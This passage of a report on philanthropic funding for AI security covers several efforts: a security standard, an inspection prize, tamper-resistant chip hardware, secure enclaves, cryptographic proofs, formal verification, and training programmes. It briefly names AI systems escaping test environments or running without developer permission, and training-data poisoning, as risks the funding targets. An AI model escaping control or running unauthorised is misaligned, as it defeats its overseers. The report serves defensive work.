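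The budget of another young organisation gives a rough idea of the cost. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits of AI companies. According to AllMind AI, a news digest, AVERI wanted $13 million to employ 14 people for two years. That is about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads. At that rate, SFF's $439,000 for Security Level 5 would support one person for about eleven months. The Institute lists six people on its SL5 team. Some may work part-time or cost much less, but a year of their work would probably still cost more than the known grants.

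The Institute's page and the standard's acknowledgements name no donors. The rest of the money could have come from the Institute's general funds, a foundation that didn't publish the grant, or companies. The source matters because a company that paid for the standard would have a direct interest in how strict it was.

Companies contributed their employees' time. If each of the 100 people on the technical track spent just a week on the project, they contributed about two years of work by expensive specialists. The $439,000 donation may therefore have helped produce something worth much more. The companies' willingness to help also suggests that some of them might have paid for a standard themselves.

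### What the government was writing anyway

NIST has been working on related standards with public money. In July 2026, it published a draft, SP 800-239, and invited comments until 25 September. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) examines threats to AI data centres and gaps in their protection. It starts from earlier security work on supercomputers, which also link large numbers of processors to work on one task. Guo works in NIST's Computer Security Division and Tomlinson in its Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

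The law firm Wiley explains in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the draft carries out part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*, which appears to be the page for a July 2026 workshop, cites the same plan. NIST has also started a series of overlays for organisations that develop or use AI. It describes them as a starting point and doesn't require anyone to use them.

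The government therefore had its own reasons to work on the subject, and some official guidance would probably have appeared without philanthropic money. Donors may still have affected its timing and ambition. The SL5 work came out four months before NIST's draft and contains detailed controls against the most capable states, while NIST's draft offers an analysis with basic recommendations. NIST could borrow from the SL5 work for its draft and later overlays, since NIST and the SL5 work use the same catalogue.

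### A prize for inspecting a competitor

A standard is more useful if outsiders check whether companies meet it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies, and propose four levels of assurance. AVERI, Brundage's institute, has raised $7.5 million, about 17 times the known grants to Security Level 5. AllMind AI lists Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures, Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company among AVERI's donors. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* adds that some of the money came from employees of AI companies. AVERI's work covers more than security, so its funding belongs in the broad count. So do SFF's 2026 grants to the company Authensor, $29,000 from Tallinn and $71,000 from Moskovitz, for "AI safety evaluation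 security auditing".

AVERI plans to study standards and policy but not to carry out audits. The prize from Survival and Flourishing Corp is meant to start inspections for dangers such as a leak from the lab or an AI system escaping from its test environment.

Yang (2026), in *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, describes the format. The prize is open only to non-governmental bodies, and each inspection needs three participants:

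- an independent supervisor, with expertise in auditing AI, which starts the inspection and takes the main responsibility for it on the public's behalf
- a leading AI company, which the supervisor hires as a contractor to supply extra experts, computing power and AI tools
- a second leading AI company, which agrees to let them inspect its security.

If two companies inspected each other, each would be the contractor in one inspection and the subject of the other. The case for involving competitors is that a model that escapes or is stolen endangers other AI companies as well as the public. Competitors also employ many of the people who best understand how such models work.

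The size of the prize depends on other donors. Tallinn will give at least $5 million, plus up to $5 million more at a matching rate of one to two. The stated maximum of $20 million only makes sense if he adds one dollar for every two from others. If others give *x* million dollars, where *x* is at most 10, the prize in millions is:

5 + *x* + *x*/2

The prize is $5 million if nobody else contributes. If others give $4 million, Tallinn adds $2 million and the prize reaches $11 million. If they give $10 million, it reaches $20 million. Until other donors commit money, it is safest to count only the first $5 million, which Tallinn has promised but will have to pay only if somebody wins.

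To win, a supervisor would have to persuade one company to open its security to inspectors and another to help inspect it. Yang doesn't specify how thorough an inspection must be, though a brief visit to a few offices would be much easier to arrange than an attempt to break into a company's network. Yang also doesn't say whether one inspection is enough or the companies must inspect each other.

The inspected company would also risk a competitor's engineers learning its training methods in conversation. The supervisor could reduce this risk by deciding what the visiting engineers see, but the agreement would take a lot of negotiation. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a smaller project that tested a method for evaluating Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on protected hardware. By Nvidia's measurements, the protection added less than 5% to the computing work,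 and the main expense was legal agreements and code review. An inspection involving two competitors would probably need more of both. The $5 million prize is also small for companies of this size, so it may do more to attract a capable supervisor than to change a company's mind.

Political pressure might be more persuasive. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to put minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by the end of January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. If the audits cover security, they could achieve part of what the prize is for without any of Tallinn's money. The audits alone wouldn't win the prize, because a company can hire an auditor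 without letting in a competitor's engineers.

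## Which protective technologies have donors financed?

Donors have paid for tamper-resistant hardware, protected areas inside chips, cryptographic proofs about models, and tools for proving that software is correct. The main purpose of most of these grants is to let outsiders verify what a company or country does with AI, with protection of model weights as a side benefit. The largest grant, $10.9 million from Open Philanthropy to the nonprofit OpenMined, was for ways to test a model without seeing its weights.

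### Tamper-resistant enclosures and FlexHEGs

In 2024, SFF ran a separate round for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. A FlexHEG is a tamper-resistant device on an AI chip that can enforce or prove rules about the chip's use. It has a small processor that checks the chip's work, and an enclosure that protects both from physical interference. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) describes how the parts should work together:

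1. The parties to an agreement approve a rule, such as a limit on the size of training runs, and send it to the device in a cryptographically secure form.
2. The device passes every instruction through the checking processor before the main chip can run it.
3. The processor compares the work with the rule and blocks anything that breaks it.
4. Sensors check for physical tampering. They have their own power source, so cutting the electricity doesn't disable them.
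5. If the sensors detect tampering, the device disables the chip.

Rules can be sent to the chip, but nobody can collect data from it without the owner's permission. The fund also required grantees to publish their designs by default, so that rival governments could inspect them. It allowed exceptions for parts such as tamper detectors, which may work less well once attackers have studied them.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists nine grants funded by Tallinn, the biotechnology entrepreneur Blake Borgeson, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies.

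| Recipient | Tallinn | FLI | Borgeson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | $1,094,000 | None | $135,000 | $1,229,000 |
| Earendil, Security Layers Project | $682,000 | None | $96,000 | $778,000 |
| Earendil, Standards Infrastructure Project | $547,000 | None | $17,000 | $564,000 |
| University of Southern California | None | $493,000 | $19,000 | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $376,000 | None | $85,000 | $461,000 |
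| Oregon State University | None | $254,000 | $17,000 | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | None | $209,000 | $24,000 | $233,000 |
| Mila, an AI institute in Quebec | None | $23,000 | $6,000 | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | None | $21,000 | $1,000 | $22,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,699,000** | **$1,000,000** | **$400,000** | **$4,099,000** |

About three-quarters of the money went to three companies: Amodo Design, Earendil and TamperSec. The fund had asked applicants what they would deliver and when. It wanted working prototypes within 12 months and was willing to pay extra for speed. But it recorded every grant as general support and named a project only for each of Earendil's two grants, so outsiders can't tell which part of the device each recipient agreed to build.

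Tallinn also paid for FlexHEG prototypes outside this round. For 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $500,000 for the company Saturn Data, $200,000 for the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure and two grants of $100,000 each for Jacob Lagerros. These add up to $900,000, but the true total may be lower because some entries could describe the same money. Lagerros co-founded Lightcone, according to Catalyze Impact's *Q&A with Jacob Lagerros*, and the same charity received his grants and Lightcone's.

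TamperSec has the clearest connection to weight protection. In a job advertisement on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h describes its product as an enclosure that prevents tiny physical changes to AI chips. The enclosure would stop attackers from stealing weights or confidential data and from disabling any rules built into the chip. TamperSec has received about $1.06 million through SFF, counting its 2026 grants and its share of the 2024 round.

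Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* explains how such an enclosure could work. A fine mesh of sensors surrounds the hardware. If somebody cuts or drills through the mesh, its electrical properties change and the device erases its cryptographic keys. If the weights on the machine are encrypted, a thief who then gets inside can't read them.

An engineer with SFF support has tested destroying a chip with a small explosive charge, because erasing only its keys leaves the chip intact for an attacker to study. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, reports eight tests. Four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three had little or no clear effect. The speaker called the method reliable and suitable for immediate deployment, which seems too optimistic given the three failures.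 The tests also left out the tamper sensor that would have to trigger the charge, and a usable product would need safety certification.

Other prototypes exist, but there is little public evidence about how well they resist attack. The directory of Protocol Labs, a technology company, lists an unnamed team that is designing tamper-proof computing hardware with philanthropic seed money. The team reports showing prototypes at the AI Security Forum, a meeting on protecting AI systems, but doesn't mention anyone trying to break them.

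### Would a FlexHEG stop a thief?

The fund wanted FlexHEGs to resist tampering even by governments, but it didn't expect them to be unbreakable. It argued that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, so a government that wanted to break a rule on training would have to tamper with many of them. If each attempt were expensive and often ruined the chip, breaking the rule wouldn't be worthwhile.

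This is a good argument about training runs but not about theft, because a thief has to succeed only once, against the few machines that hold a copy of the weights. RAND's strongest class of attacker can spend up to $1 billion on one operation, so a cost of several million dollars per machine would not deter it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against well-resourced physical attackers, possibly including states, among the open problems.

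Longview distinguishes between attackers by how much they mind getting caught. It thinks hardware probably can't stop a hostile state that tampers openly. It sees the most promise against those who would cheat only in secret, because a good chance of detection might deter them. Theft is again the harder case, because nobody can retrieve a stolen file, while other countries can punish a government that breaks a treaty. Finding a broken seal a month later therefore helps much less with a theft than with a treaty violation. To protect weights, the enclosure has to erase the keys before the attacker reaches them.

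Enclosures could still make theft much harder for weaker attackers, such as a technician with a few minutes alone beside a server. The company that owns the weights also has an advantage over treaty inspectors because it controls the building and can post guards around the enclosure, whereas FlexHEGs have to work even when the building's owner is the one tampering.

Longview also asked for a device to guard against theft by securely enforcing the limit on outgoing data that RAND and the SL5 standard recommend. Software can easily impose such a limit, but an insider who controls the software can remove it. Longview therefore wanted tamper-resistant limiters, and contests in which one team builds a limiter and another tries to get around it. It expected to spend $2 million to $10 million on the whole call, which also covered checking where chips are, licences that chips need to run at full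 speed, and conferences. This range was a budget, so it can't be counted in a total of grants.

### Trusted execution environments

A company can encrypt a model's weights on a disk, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. A trusted execution environment (TEE), or secure enclave, protects the weights while the chip is using them. It is an area of the chip whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that a TEE encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for the computation. The protection holds even if an attacker has taken over the operating system.

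The owner of the weights also has to know that a remote machine contains a TEE and is running the right program. The usual solution is attestation, in which the chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key in the hardware. The owner checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with the expected one, and releases the key that decrypts the weights only if they match.

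Open Philanthropy granted OpenMined $10,943,400 to use TEEs for evaluating leading AI models. The grant covers two years and follows earlier support in September 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*, which reproduces the funder's description. It is more than two and a half times the size of SFF's whole FlexHEG round.

The work has produced software that people have used to test a commercial model. MINT Research describes a first demonstration that OpenMined gave in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. It used GPT-2, a small and very old model, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of a secret test. In the summer of 2026, Brundage's institute AVERI used OpenMined's software, PySyft, to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with questions that Google could not see.

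A TEE normally protects one user from the owner of the machine. In the Gemini test, two users of the same machine also needed protection from each other. Google wanted to hide its weights and some of its code, and AVERI wanted to hide its questions. They could agree in advance on a program for the TEE to run, but then AVERI had to approve code that Google wouldn't show it. OpenMined split the code into small pieces and let Google black out some of them. A checking program then confirmed that the hidden pieces could use only approved functions, none of which could send data over the network. This let AVERI know that the code couldn't leak its questions without having to read all of it.

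The test didn't fully follow this design. AVERI knowingly accepted that some of Google's code went unchecked. Google's own services also signed the attestation, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some degree. The model fitted on a single chip, and the project next aims to repeat the test on clusters of chips.

The method's benefit for protecting weights was modest, because evaluators usually send their questions to a company's model over the internet, which also keeps the weights with the company. The method also kept the questions secret, which was new. It might help protect weights indirectly, because outside evaluators could examine a model more deeply without receiving a copy. But it would do little about a spy already inside the company, and the grant belongs in the broad count.

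Trustless TEE, which received $344,000 from Tallinn and $830,000 from Moskovitz in SFF's 2026 round, aims to fix a weakness of TEEs themselves. It is probably the project of the same name at Flashbots, a blockchain research company. Flashbots' *About the Trustless TEEs category* points out that users cannot check whether a chip contains a hidden backdoor and must trust whoever has physical access to it, such as a cloud company. Flashbots' *Project T-TEE* says the project was originally meant to make TEEs more suitable for blockchain applications.

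*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) proposes three measures that could together remove much of the need for trust:

- Each chip derives its secret key from tiny accidental differences in its own material, so the manufacturer doesn't have to install a key and can't keep a copy.
- The chip mixes its secrets with random numbers while it computes and repeats some steps, so that stray signals reveal less and deliberate faults are easier to catch.
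- The designers publish the chip's design, and inspectors compare images of finished chips with it.

Many "open" hardware projects publish only part of the design, the code that describes what a chip does. Flashbots' *Trustless TEE update. August 24* argues that nobody can compare this code with a physical chip. An inspector needs the layout files, which show where each part of the chip goes. A chip that passed such an inspection could protect model weights from a dishonest manufacturer as well as from a thief, but it would have to compete with the speed of commercial AI chips or work alongside them.

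Chip makers are already developing TEEs for their own customers. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia and AMD are both building them into their hardware, and Anthropic has published a study of how TEEs could protect both users' data and the model. Donors probably add little by funding another ordinary TEE, but they can add more by funding independent scrutiny. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of Nvidia's system, found that Nvidia has opened some components to inspection but keeps most of them closed. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a similar problem with cloud companies, whose customers often have to trust the company's own check that a TEE is genuine. Longview's call addressed this gap by offering to fund attacks on the security features of leading chips, including Nvidia's H100.

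### Proofs that keep the weights hidden

Cryptography can check some claims about a model without special hardware. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended a $615,000 gift to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign for Daniel Kang's research on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Longterm Wiki's *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign — Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits* describes the purpose as letting outsiders evaluate AI models while the weights stay secret. The project was a response to a call for proposals on the responsible governance of AI, and the gift covers two years.

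Suppose that *w* is a model's weights and *f*(*w*, *x*) is its answer to a question *x*. The developer first publishes a commitment *C*, a short string that reveals nothing about *w* but fits no other weights that the developer could find. The evaluator sends *x*. The developer runs the model and returns an answer *y*, together with a proof of this statement:

There are weights *w* that match *C*, and *f*(*w*, *x*) = *y*.

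The evaluator can check the proof using only *C*, *x* and *y*. The developer therefore can't substitute a better-behaved model partway through the test. To learn whether the public gets the same model, somebody would also have to check the answers users receive against *C*.

The main obstacle is that producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, published by IFP, a think tank that favours the FlexHEG approach, calls the present overhead "egregious". The developer also has to see *x* to run the model, so this method, unlike OpenMined's, doesn't keep the evaluator's questions secret. Like the OpenMined grant, this one removes a reason to refuse outside checks, but it does little against theft because the original weights stay on the developer's machines, where a thief could still copy them.

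### Formal verification and security tools

Many thefts begin with a mistake in ordinary software. Formal verification could remove whole classes of such mistakes from the programs that guard model weights. For example, a specification might require that no outside request can make the program reveal its encryption key. A proof would establish this for every possible request, including those that testers never try. Few specialists can do this work, but Miyazono (2025) suggests in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following* that AI could soon make up for the shortage.

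A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so the program can still be unsafe if the specification omits a requirement. A proof about software also doesn't prevent an attacker from bribing an employee or altering the chip.

Atlas Computing, a nonprofit headed by Evan Miyazono, develops and promotes AI tools for formal verification. It started in October 2023 and raised nearly $1 million, mainly from SFF and Protocol Labs, according to its launch announcement. In 2026, SFF recommended nearly three times that amount for Atlas. Schmidt Sciences' page on Miyazono describes one Atlas project, a tool that helps people write and check specifications.

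| Recipient | Round | From Tallinn | From Moskovitz | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Computing | 2026 | $2,049,000 | $727,000 | Formal verification tools |
| Ulyssean | 2025 | $186,000 | None | Security for AI data centres |
| Ulyssean | 2026 | $92,000 | $246,000 | AI verification and security tools |
| James Payor | 2025 | $202,000 | None | Probably the foundations of formal verification |
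| Stanford University | 2026 | $35,000 plus $40,000 in matching pledges | None | Verification for safe AI with Lean, a proof checker |
| Oath Technologies | 2026 | $2,732,000 | $243,000 | Unknown |

Oath Technologies is the largest recipient here and the hardest to classify. The fund recorded its grant only as general support, paid through Convergent Research. Atlas's 2026 money went through the same charity, but that is weak evidence about Oath's work. Convergent Research's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* describes a "science studio" that starts research organisations to remove bottlenecks in science generally. Until Oath's work is known, its $2,975,000 should be left out of both the narrow and broad counts. Including it would raise SFF's 2026 total for hardware, TEEs and formal verification by more than half.

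Ulyssean is much easier to classify, because its business is securing AI data centres. Jacob Lagerros founded it in 2025, a year after he received FlexHEG money. In Crowd Supply's *Thank you to Ulyssean for supporting Teardown 2025!* (2025), the company describes work ranging from opening up AI chips for study to formally verifying all of its own software and hardware. Ulyssean fits the narrow count, although the 2026 grant also covers tools for verifying how people use AI.

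SFF's money probably covers only a small part of Ulyssean's costs. The company advertised salaries of $200,000 to $500,000 a year, so the $524,000 from both rounds would pay one senior engineer for about a year, or a junior one for two and a half. Ulyssean also has private investors, some of whom work at Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. If AI companies become its customers, they may cover the rest.

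Theorem has also moved from philanthropy to business. Coefficient Giving, which funded it, says Theorem began as a research nonprofit and later became a startup backed by Y Combinator, which invests in young companies. Coefficient Giving doesn't give the size of its grant. Better protection for weights would be a by-product of Theorem's work.

Some philanthropic money may reach formal verification through RAND. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project that RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology conceived and paid for. Galois and another company, Math, Inc., set out to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux version of WireGuard, a program that creates encrypted connections between computers. The lines cover the "handshake", in which two machines establish shared keys. AI companies and other businesses could use a verified WireGuard to protect traffic between their servers. Neither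 the project's cost nor the share that came from donors is public.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, funds similar work on a smaller scale. Its *Secure AI Grant* offers $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, typically in grants of $10,000 to $300,000. Security technologies such as formal verification and cryptography are one of the programme's four subjects. Another is neurotechnology, including brain-computer interfaces, so most of the spending could fall outside AI security. The programme's grantees include OpenMined.

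### Early research on attacks against machine learning

In 2021, before any of these hardware projects, Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 for the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, where Gary McGraw led research on the security of machine learning. According to Longterm Wiki's *Berryville Institute of Machine Learning — Machine Learning Security Research*, McGraw's team would classify known attacks on machine learning, investigate how a system's representation of information affects its risks, and carry out an architectural risk analysis. This type of analysis looks for weaknesses in how the parts of a system fit together, rather than mistakes in individual lines of code.

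Known attacks on machine learning include poisoning a model's training data, causing errors with specially made inputs, and copying a model's behaviour by querying it many times. An attacker can do all of this without breaking into a data centre. RAND's later catalogue concentrates on theft of model weights, so it overlaps only partly with Berryville's work. The Berryville grant still fits the narrow count, because tampering with a model is an attack on an AI system even if nothing is stolen.

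## How have funders tried to supply security experts?

Funders first tried to hire a security expert, then supported advice and training to bring more people into the field. Since late 2025, their programmes have mostly been aimed at experienced professionals and people who could found organisations. One bootcamp cost about $11,200 per place, but no one has published a count of how many participants went on to protect AI systems.

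### A search that found nobody

Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time information security expert in February 2018. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser, two of its staff members, wrote that the search had not yet succeeded. They wanted someone to judge which security measures were feasible, help the organisations Open Philanthropy funded adopt them, and bring more security experts into work on global catastrophic risks.

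Senior security professionals described a "seller's market". A talented expert could run a large team at a technology company for a six- or seven-figure salary, and a job with a foundation would do less for their reputation. The foundation job also didn't match any standard title, which might put off cautious candidates.

Higher pay would have solved only part of the problem. Open Philanthropy knew little about the security profession, so it had trouble judging candidates. The person it hired would learn where other organisations' systems were weak, which made a bad hire dangerous. Grantees might also feel obliged to work with their funder's expert despite misgivings.

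Open Philanthropy also funded security services, which avoided the hiring problem. Its *Wavefront Security Cybersecurity Services* records a grant of $206,464 to subsidise these services for nonprofits. The grant falls outside the narrow count because securing a charity's email doesn't protect an AI company's model weights.

Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested that people already worried about catastrophic risks consider becoming security experts. They worried that stolen AI could be misused and that thefts could speed up a race in which developers skimp on safety work. A specialist who had thought about these dangers for years might focus more on hostile states than an equally skilled colleague would, and might mind the lower prestige less.

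Their best guess was that such people should train in a top industry team, for example at Google, or perhaps at an intelligence agency. They said they hadn't looked closely into how to do this. They recommended the change only to people who could accept the risk of not finding a relevant job within a couple of years.

### Did their forecast come true?

Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated 2019 demand at roughly 3 to 15 security experts in jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risks, mostly in AI. They thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years, and at least "plausible" that it would exceed 75.

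Chaver, who works at Coefficient Giving, later estimated in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* that about 120 people had done significant work on a group of five AI security problems. Many did so only part-time, so the total was equivalent to roughly 40 to 60 full-time workers. Chaver made the estimate in late 2025 or 2026 by listing organisations and guessing how many people at each had contributed. Chaver called the investigation relatively shallow, and it probably missed some independent and secret work.

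Some of the 40 to 60 full-time equivalents may be hardware engineers or AI researchers rather than security experts, because the five problems include verifying what large computers are doing and getting useful work from AI systems that might be untrustworthy. If only half were security experts, there would be 20 to 30 of them, which is close to the threshold of 25.

But the forecast was about demand, and Chaver counted only people who were already working. Employers also had posts they couldn't fill, so demand was higher than that count. Demand has therefore probably passed 25, about three years before the deadline. Whether it has passed 75 depends on the definition. Including everyone who advised the SL5 Task Force would bring the total closer to 75, but many of them had other jobs.

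The forecast deserves only modest credit, because it called the outcome "plausible" and so would not have been wrong if the outcome hadn't happened, and because Open Philanthropy could help make it come true by paying for the jobs. Chaver's findings more clearly support the 2019 post's other prediction, that the shortage would continue. Using the same rough method, Chaver estimated that 150 to 200 people were working on protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks, more than on all five shortlisted problems combined.

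### Does a security expert need to care about the mission?

The nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which advises people on doing good through their careers, helped Zabel and Muehlhauser find interested readers. In April 2023, it ranked information security among the best careers it had studied. Its article *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* reports that AI companies often described security jobs as important but hard to fill. It also cites a US government projection that employment of information security analysts would grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031.

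That growth makes the advice safer to follow, because someone who never finds a job protecting AI can still earn a good living. It is less helpful to donors, because ordinary employers will compete for the people whose training donors have paid for, just as they competed for the expert Open Philanthropy couldn't hire.

Bloomfield, who wrote the full career review for 80,000 Hours, recommended spending the first few years somewhere with good security practices and experienced colleagues. Small charities often can't train beginners. A newcomer at a well-run company can see what good security looks like and what stops organisations from achieving it. The advice is sensible, but someone who started in 2023 might not be ready to lead a difficult project for some years.

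Bloomfield also argued that specialists can do much more good at an organisation whose cause they understand. A reader asked why an AI safety group couldn't hire ordinary professionals and explain its concerns to them. The reply gave two examples. In one, contractors at a company with altruistic aims wrote security policies suited to reassuring customers, and warned staff not to be the reason for a lost sale. In the other, the head of security at a large technology company suggested that AI companies buy insurance against a breach, which would protect their finances but not help people harmed by a stolen model.

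The reader then proposed a consultancy to help organisations choose and brief contractors, which would need far fewer specialists with a personal interest in the cause. One well-informed person could set the goals and leave much of the technical work to contractors, although the insurance example shows that a competent professional can overlook the public harm that donors care about most. The reply accepted that contractors can do well at specific technical tasks, such as installing a security product. The number of committed specialists the field needs therefore depends on how much of the work requires judgement about the mission, which two anecdotes can't establish.

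### From beginners to experienced professionals

Open Philanthropy also paid for training directly. Good Ventures lists a grant of $223,134 to Conjecture, an AI company, for a four-week bootcamp to teach twenty people how to secure advanced AI systems, or about $11,157 per person.

This was almost certainly the AI Security Bootcamp (AISB) in London in August 2025. That course also lasted four weeks and had Open Philanthropy's support, and its creator, Pranav Gade, works at Conjecture. It taught security to people who already understood machine learning. They studied cryptography and computer networks first, then the security of AI chips and supply chains, and finally attacks on models, such as hiding harmful behaviour in training data. Participants spent most of each day programming in pairs. In the last week they worked with a mentor on a project, such as building a defence or reproducing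 a famous attack in a controlled setting.

The organisers aimed the four-week course at people near the start of their "journey into security". Four weeks is enough time to teach an AI engineer to notice common security mistakes, but not to train someone to defend a data centre against an intelligence agency.

The second course, in Singapore in April 2026, reversed the approach: AISB sought 10 to 12 security professionals with at least five years of practical experience and didn't require any knowledge of AI. Participants learned the basics of machine learning before they arrived, then spent seven days on AI security, including a session on RAND's weights report. An experienced security professional can learn the essentials of AI much faster than an AI engineer can gain five years of security experience, so this format probably gets people to useful work sooner.

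It also required less from participants and probably from donors. The organisers paid for the course and accommodation but generally not for travel, and they held it in the same fortnight as two large security conferences in the city. They didn't name a funder. The Singapore AI Safety Hub, which provided local support, is listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round for $474,000 from Tallinn and up to $496,000 more in matching pledges. That money was for general support, so it belongs only in the broad count, if at all.

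Heron, an AI security careers group that started with Open Philanthropy's support, also looks for experienced people. Its head of cyber security led the security side of the Singapore course. According to the listing *Heron AI Security Fellowship*, fellows work remotely in small teams for four months, for 8 to 30 hours a week, and receive $1,000 to $2,000 for each stage they complete. They also get computing power and may co-write papers, according to a second listing, *AI Security Fellowship*. AI generated the text of both listings, so the details may be unreliable.

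Heron runs the fellowship with Apart Research, an AI safety research group, and asks applicants to rank the projects they would like to join. Even if there were four stages at $2,000 each, somebody working 30 hours a week would earn only about $16 an hour, so the pay suits people who keep their jobs. A security engineer can try AI work in the evenings, and Heron can see how well that person works before anyone offers a full-time post.

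### Security within larger fellowships

MATS, a nonprofit that trains researchers in AI alignment and security, has a security track alongside tracks in subjects such as policy and AI theory. According to MATS's *Systems Security*, strong past candidates have come from corporate security teams, chip design, cryptography and government. ML experience helps but is not required. Fellows finish with something concrete, such as a security audit, a prototype defence or a demonstration of an attack.

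For summer 2026, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend for 12 weeks and $12,000 of computing power, as well as housing, meals and travel. A fellow who uses all the computing power costs $27,000, before living expenses and staff. For winter 2027, MATS raised the stipend to $6,400 a month and offers up to $16,000 a month of computing power on technical tracks.

MATS says over 80% of fellows receive an extension of 6 to 12 months after the first 12 weeks, with a stipend of $7,680 and $8,000 of computing power each month. The extension alone would cost between about $94,000 and $188,000 for a fellow who used all the computing power. This buys far more than a bootcamp does, since a fellow might complete a substantial piece of research in that time.

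MATS says it had supported 446 fellows by the time of its summer 2026 call, and that about 80% of its alumni were working directly in AI safety or security. About a tenth had co-founded startups in the field, including Theorem, a formal verification company. These figures cover all of MATS's subjects, most of which aren't security, so they don't show how many people it has supplied to protect AI systems.

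AI companies now run their own, higher-paying fellowships. Anthropic offers its security fellows $3,850 a week for four months, or roughly $65,000. The entire grant for the London bootcamp would pay just over three fellows at that rate. Anthropic doesn't require previous experience, and over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers. Applications were open again in September 2026 for a January start, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026).

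The programme's name is a little misleading, though, because Anthropic wants these fellows to help it use AI to defend code and infrastructure, which is mostly the general cyber defence that both counts exclude. A fellow might learn skills that would later help to protect model weights, but that isn't the programme's main purpose. The company and philanthropic programmes also recruit through some of the same people. Constellation, which runs a workspace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, manages the fellowship's applications and interviews. Coefficient Giving offers participants in its incubator access to the same workspace.

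### Paying people to found organisations

Open Philanthropy was interested in senior people before 2026. The expert it looked for in 2018 would have been senior. *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (Hazell, 2023) listed the people Open Philanthropy most hoped would apply for its career transition funding, including a security specialist who had helped to protect a major technology company and now wanted to keep advanced AI from being stolen. The funding could pay for study, professional certificates or time to explore a new career.

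Coefficient Giving has since set out what it thinks is missing. Chaver describes three stages: a research organisation such as RAND defines a problem, a technical organisation develops a solution, and companies adopt it through sales, standards or regulation. The first stage is the most mature. Few organisations outside the AI companies work on the second, and often nobody is working on what the researchers have proposed. Training more beginners won't fix this if there is no organisation to employ them. Chaver therefore lists founders among the scarcest people, along with mid-career security engineers, AI infrastructure engineers and people who can write standards.

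The Navigators Incubator is Coefficient Giving's main attempt to find security experts. Its first group, recruited in 2026, works on AI security. Participants get six months to two years to study a problem and plan a project, ideally one with a clear path to $10 million or more. Individuals and teams of up to three can apply. Coefficient Giving aims to match each participant's current salary, up to a cap, and pays research costs.

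The funder particularly wants people who have built SL5 facilities, worked in intelligence, or protected systems at AI companies and large cloud providers. It lists problems that need an "owner", including theft of weights, secret tampering with models, and AI systems that run without their developer's permission. Participants might start a nonprofit, a company or a team within an existing organisation, or take a suitable job.

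Salary matching addresses one reason the 2018 search failed. Experts no longer have to take a large pay cut to work on the problem, at least below the cap. The programme also offers the chance to lead an organisation, which a job advising a foundation didn't. Experts still take a risk, since a place in the incubator doesn't guarantee a grant, but Coefficient Giving will help participants who don't get one find another job.

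This arrangement gives one funder a lot of influence over a new organisation. The funder's staff choose the founder, pay the founder's salary, help write the plan and then decide whether to fund it. They may know the founder's strengths better than they could from an application, but may also find it harder to reject a plan they helped shape. Participants can look for money elsewhere, and Coefficient Giving offers to introduce those who start companies to investors.

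Others in the field have also begun to support founders. Catalyze Impact finds co-founders, advisers and funding for people who want to start AI safety and security organisations. In 2025, SFF recommended that Tallinn give it $74,000. MATS added a track for founders in autumn 2026. That year, Kairos and Constellation argued that AI safety lacked managers, operators and founders because ambitious young people took research fellowships even when research didn't suit them. They had a stake in the argument because they announced a residency to train people for these roles, but they also had two years' experience of running talent programmes.

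### Does the field need security specialists or engineers?

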